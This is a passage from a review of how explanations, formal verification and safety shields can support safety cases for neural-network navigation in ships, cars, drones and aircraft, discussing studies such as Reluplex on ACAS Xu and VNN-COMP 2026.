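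The four officers each watched four traffic situations and accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of them refused the proposal for meeting two oncoming ships, mostly because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and then choose a manoeuvre that departed from the rules. One participant, presumably the only officer who accepted this proposal, said the comparison had made it easier to accept. The explanation may have helped that officer recognise a good manoeuvre, or it may have encouraged too much reliance on the system. The study can't show which, because it had no correct answers to judge the decisions against and no group without explanations.

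The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested a higher workload. In the first, simple encounter, one officer paid little attention to the explanation because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The study couldn't test this because participants could pause and rewind the video. The team suggests providing explanations on request. This seems reasonable, although an officer who has misunderstood a situation may not realise that they need to request one.

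### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman and Kirsh (2024, *What Did My Car Say?*) ran a simulated driving study with 232 participants, varying how accurately an automated car explained its actions while keeping the driving identical. Explanation errors reduced people's comfort, their willingness to rely on the car and their satisfaction with the explanations. They also lowered people's ratings of the car's driving. The effect was stronger when the error was serious or the situation more dangerous.

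A later thesis, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), gives the averages. Comfort fell from 4.59 with accurate explanations to 3.48 with minor errors and 2.71 with major ones. Willingness to rely on the car, a yes-or-no choice that the thesis converts to a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 3.65 to 2.43 and 1.60. If 1 stands for "no" and 10 for "yes", about 29% of choices favoured the car with accurate explanations, 16% with minor errors and 7% with major ones.

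Lower trust after a wrong explanation is reasonable if the same faulty process produces both the explanation and the driving. But a post-hoc method can be wrong about a network that drives well. Passengers would then trust the network less and might take over when they should not. The study measured opinions and stated preferences, so it doesn't show how often this would happen or whether such takeovers would be dangerous.

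*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) asked 20 people how incorrect explanations would affect their comfort and sense of safety, and tested the hypothesis that 60% would feel less comfortable. With so few participants, any result from 8 to 16 people would have been compatible with that hypothesis, so the test could not reveal much.

To find out whether explanations make driving safer, researchers would have to measure what drivers do when they take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) shows how to do this in a simulator, where drivers took control in nine scenarios that combined three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks. The researchers measured reaction times and assessed the quality of each takeover using the drivers' own ratings and objective measures.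 They related the results to how well drivers understood the situation and how much spare mental capacity they had.

The experiment did not test explanations, but its two factors suggest why they could either help or hinder drivers. An explanation may improve a driver's understanding of the situation while using up the spare capacity needed to respond. A useful follow-up would give some drivers accurate explanations, some wrong ones and some none, and compare how they take over. It should also include situations where the right decision is not to take over, because prompting more takeovers is not necessarily an improvement.

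### A talking guide dog

People who cannot see where a robot is going depend most on what it tells them. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot led 12 people along a corridor with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model turned a list of detected obstacles, and in some conditions the planned path, into spoken messages of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". These messages describe the robot's plan without explaining how it was calculated.

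Each participant tried three versions twice and rated them on a five-point scale.

| Messages | Interval | Satisfaction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned path | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned path, with a longer memory of past frames | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Only the difference between the last two versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sighted participants found the more frequent messages excessive, but the two blind participants did not report being overloaded. The third version also used more past frames, so the lower rating may not be due to frequency alone. Trust and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.949, which is partly to be expected because people answered both sets of questions after the same walk, and the trust questions also covered how well the robot communicated.

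The study did not measure whether the messages helped anyone avoid an obstacle. The robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, and its object detector missed walls and support beams, which some participants bumped into. Yet both blind participants trusted the robot more because its messages were definite, and one explained that "it wasn't guessing". The eight-word limit left little room to express uncertainty, so a wrong message could sound as certain as a correct one.

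## What can an explanation contribute to showing that a vehicle is safe?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in all the conditions it is intended for. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this drone is acceptably safe over farmland in daylight", and divides it into narrower ones: the camera detects people at 50 metres, the network steers the drone away from them, and the motors respond in time. Each narrow claim needs its own evidence, such as test flights, a calculation or a proof. Post-hoc methods have difficulty supporting claims about all intended conditions, because an explanation of one command is evidence about only one situation.

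### Three thousand good decisions

Suppose engineers watch $n$ independent decisions and none of them is a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

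By what statisticians call the rule of three, the failure rate could still be one in 1,000 after 3,000 good decisions. At that rate, a drone that makes ten decisions a second would fail every 100 seconds on average. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation implies, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, and 3,000 of them cover only five minutes of flight.

Suppose the engineers also explain all 3,000 decisions, and every explanation looks sensible. The explanations concern decisions the engineers already knew were good and add no new situations, so $n$ is still 3,000 and the bound is still one in 1,000. An explanation could lower the bound only by revealing a rule that is certain to hold in untested situations, and neither an attribution nor an approximate surrogate can do that.

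Explanations are better at refuting a safety claim than at supporting one. A network might rely on a wrong cue, such as the dashboard light in the example of causal confusion, in 5% of its decisions and still get those decisions right. Watching it drive would not reveal the problem. If an explanation method exposes the cue every time the network uses it, explaining about 60 randomly chosen decisions gives a 95% chance of catching at least one case. If the method exposes the cue only half the time, it takes about 120. That is a modest amount of work for a finding that could stop a release. But if the engineers find no wrong cue, they have only put an upper limit on how often the network uses the kinds of cue their method can detect.

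### Where explanations help

The most natural use of explanations is therefore to look for wrong cues before release. There are few published examples from navigation, and most come from recorded drives and simulators. Attribution showed that one planner had learned not to rely on its rear camera. Counterfactual images showed that another network would change from "stop" to "move forward" when the light turned green, even with a stopped car in the way. These findings are useful, but they concern research models, not vehicles that a manufacturer repaired as a result.

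Engineers can also use explanations to choose new tests, for example by starting with the recordings that have the highest risk scores, as in the study of six-camera planners. To estimate the overall failure rate on the road with the rule of three, they would need a separate random sample, because the scenes selected this way are not typical.

After an accident, an investigator can ask whether the vehicle would have braked if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat. To answer, the investigator needs the network's exact weights at the time, the inputs it received and, if it is recurrent, its hidden state. The investigator first reruns the network to confirm that it reproduces the recorded command, and changes the scene only if it does.

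Recorders that the law requires may not store enough data to rerun a navigation network after an accident. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires a record of events such as when the system was switched on, asked the driver to take over or was overridden. That record helps to establish who was driving, but investigators can't rerun a convolutional network from it. Published accident investigations that relied on a post-hoc explanation of a navigation network are hard to find.

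### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Formal verification addresses the problem that explanations leave open, because a proof can cover every input in a region at once. Researchers developed much of it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that it might be too large for the memory of certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 perceptrons totaling less than 3 megabytes.

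Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 adjustable parameters. It takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score is chosen. A separate network is used for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

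Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even if that many independent encounters produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 500,000 at 95% confidence. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected that simulation cannot rule out faults between the tested points, and they wrote a program that can rule out such faults.

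Reluplex proves a statement by searching for an exception to it. To check that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, it looks for an input in that region for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score:

1. Write the network as a set of linear equations, with two variables for each ReLU, one for the value before the bend and one for the value after it.
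2. Solve the equations with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, without yet requiring the two variables of each ReLU to match.
3. Repair any ReLU whose variables do not match, then repair whatever the change has upset elsewhere.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.

If every case ends in a contradiction, no exception exists and the statement is proved. Putting off the splits saves work. A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, but after the program had split about a tenth of the units, the rest were often settled too.

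| Statement | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | True for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | True for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With an aircraft straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | True | 11 hours |
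| With an aircraft near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | True | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With a large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 for each check | True | 83 hours |

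The 35 exceptions in the second row turned out to be harmless, and it was the statement that was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may advise continuing a turn even when the other aircraft is far away, which the team later judged acceptable. The exception to the rule about "weak left" was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers intended to remove it by retraining.

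These proofs do not explain why a network gives its advice, but that hardly matters for a safety case. It is useful to know that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead, whatever the reason. The sufficient reasons described earlier use similar solvers to combine proof with explanation, but each holds only around a single input.

### Correct advice and a collision

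A network can command a turn whenever an aircraft is straight ahead and still command it too late, or reverse it a few seconds later. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concern a single piece of advice, but the system is meant to avoid collisions over a whole encounter.

They therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed all advice exactly and immediately, and that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. These assumptions favoured the system. They defined a near-collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

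The method works backwards from every possible near-collision. A program divides these situations into small sets and calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision, and repeats the process for each earlier second. A path that goes back to the edge of the system's range, about 18.5 kilometres, is a complete flight from there to a near-collision. If there is no such path, the system is safe under the assumptions.

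Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which kept the number of network runs finite. The rounding itself could cause a collision, so they made the grid finer until they found flights in which the original networks also led to a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe with a stricter limit on the aircraft's own speed.

These collisions show how much a safety case can miss if it includes only proofs about single commands. Explanations of single commands have the same gap, and they lack the guarantee that a proof provides. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions don't show that a later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

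### Verification tools in 2026

The tools have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 exceptions. Reluplex had needed 50 hours for one of its proofs, and the questions it could not answer are now settled. Bak and a colleague built one of the three tools, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding program Claude Code, and it came second overall.

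A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove statements about it. The winning tool proved all 18 statements about the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But for three traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, no tool proved any of the 45 statements that small changes in brightness would leave the answer unchanged. The best tool found exceptions to 36 of them, and the other nine remained unresolved.

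The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, one of the stronger entrants, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid exception to support them. The winner gave one such answer, in a set of questions designed to contain exceptions that are hard to find. A safety case that relies on such a tool therefore needs evidence that the tool is reliable. The organisers eventually aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

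For vehicles with cameras, the greater obstacle is writing down what to prove. "An aircraft straight ahead" can be defined as a range of distances and angles, but nobody has a formula for all the pictures that contain a pedestrian. The statements to be proved about images therefore mostly concern small changes to one photograph.

One of the competition's benchmarks avoids this by attaching a picture generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the look of the scene. In 60 cases, the tools had to determine whether the steering stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula throughout a region. Several tools settled all 60, proving that it does in 59 cases and finding that it does not in the other.

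This is a proof of a surrogate's fidelity. The margin holds at every point of the region, whereas the docking trees came only with an average error. An engineer could rely on such a formula in a safety case, but it covers only images that the generator can produce and, like the early ACAS Xu proofs, concerns one command at a time.

### What regulators ask for

European aviation guidance is the most specific about explanations. In its non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for people who use the system in operation. It asks applicants to identify who needs an explanation and to document the methods that will provide it. This allows post-hoc methods without prescribing one.

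The EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. But as adopted, it leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment mostly to their own approval laws, and requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those laws. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, in areas such as employment and credit, but this right does not cover a vehicle's decision to change lanes.

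For road vehicles, Regulation 157 of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) relies on documentation, audits and tests as well as the event record. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization, calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI system is safe enough. An explanation can be part of that evidence. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has drafted its code for autonomous ships around goals and functions, and leaves the technical means largely to designers.

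None of these texts requires a heatmap, a set of Shapley values or a surrogate tree for approval. A manufacturer that submits one still has to state which claim it supports and show that the explanation accurately describes the network.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed using readable models instead of explaining black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a simplified explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary. She also disputed that readable models are less accurate, having found that they often do as well on data with meaningful, named inputs. She reasoned that when many different models fit the same data about equally well, some of them are probably readable.

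Rudin's argument is strongest for small perceptrons with inputs such as speed and distance. It calls for comparing the network with a readable controller designed for the task from the start. The docking studies did not test whether such a controller could dock the ship as well. Their trees were copies of the network, so the failure to reproduce it even with 14,000 coefficients does not count against the argument.

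The argument is weaker for cameras, because no one has written a short, readable rule that computes a steering angle from 13,200 pixels. Rudin proposes building networks whose intermediate steps a person can follow, such as networks that compare parts of a picture with training examples. A person then has to judge why the network found two parts similar.

Researchers can also bound the error of a simplified explanation, as they did in the proofs for the taxiing network, and an explanation with a small, known error may be good enough. However, a readable model is not necessarily safe. The 31-node tree that played Pong was small enough to read, but finding the starting position from which it could lose required a verification program.

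### Reasons built into the vehicle

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, likewise argue that engineers should design explainability in from the start. In their proposal, a program that reasons with explicit beliefs, goals and plans makes the high-level decisions, and neural networks do narrower jobs such as recognising objects. Their example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. If the rover goes to waypoint C instead of B, it can report its belief that an obstacle was blocking the way to B. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a forbidden place, the program tries out the instruction internally and reports the rule that prevents it.

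Since the stored belief and the plan determine the route, the explanation is faithful at that level, but it does not cover the network that recognised the obstacle. If that network mistook a shadow for a drum, the explanation would accurately describe a decision based on a false belief. The team had not yet built the system.

Some designs only look readable. In *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose among four actions and select reasons from a list of 21, such as "traffic light is green". The network calculates the action first and passes it to the part that selects the reasons, so the selected reasons cannot have caused the action. That part learns to match the reasons in the training data, and the team mainly measures how often action and reason both match. A high score would make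 the reasons plausible but would not show that they are faithful.

Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot with a critic made of 600 fuzzy rules. The critic estimates future reward and guides training, and the rules seem to help with this. With a neural network as critic, the robot's success rate collapsed after training began to rely less on demonstrations, while with the fuzzy critic it kept rising. But a neural network steers the robot. It contains a small layer of "behaviour modes" meant to be readable, but the layers that produce the command also receive the compressed laser data directly. The mode therefore may not account for the command, and explanations based on it still need the usual tests of faithfulness.

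### Shields that explain themselves

A shield leaves the network as it is and blocks any action that is too dangerous. Before the vehicle sets off, a program goes through a simplified model of the world and calculates the risk of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with $h$ steps to go:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, and the last term is the chance of an accident from $s'$ if the vehicle always takes the safest action available. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a chosen limit. If no action is below the limit, it allows only the least risky one.

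The result is usually a huge table, as hard to read as a neural network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns this table into a series of small explanations. A first decision tree classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or already unsafe. A second shows which actions the shield allows there. If someone asks about a blocked action, the program shows its likely consequences. In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The second tree shows that only braking is allowed, because the gap is less than 5 metres. Keeping the same speed would take the vehicle to position 5, from which it would hit the obstacle even if it braked.

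| Test | Shield as a table, entries | One tree for everything, nodes | First tree, nodes | Second tree, average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane highway, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |
| Taxiing aircraft, one of two versions | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Unlike the docking trees, the first tree classifies every situation in the model exactly as the shield's calculation does, so it has no fidelity error. The trees don't explain why the network prefers one permitted action to another, but that matters less for a safety case than showing that the forbidden actions cannot happen. Rieder and colleagues measured readability by the number of nodes and had not yet tested the trees on people.

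The guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate. If another driver brakes harder than the model allows, the risk figures are wrong. On a real road, the shield would also need the positions of the other cars, probably from a network that reads camera images. If that network missed a car, the shield would permit the vehicle to accelerate, and its explanation would be correct only if that car were not there.
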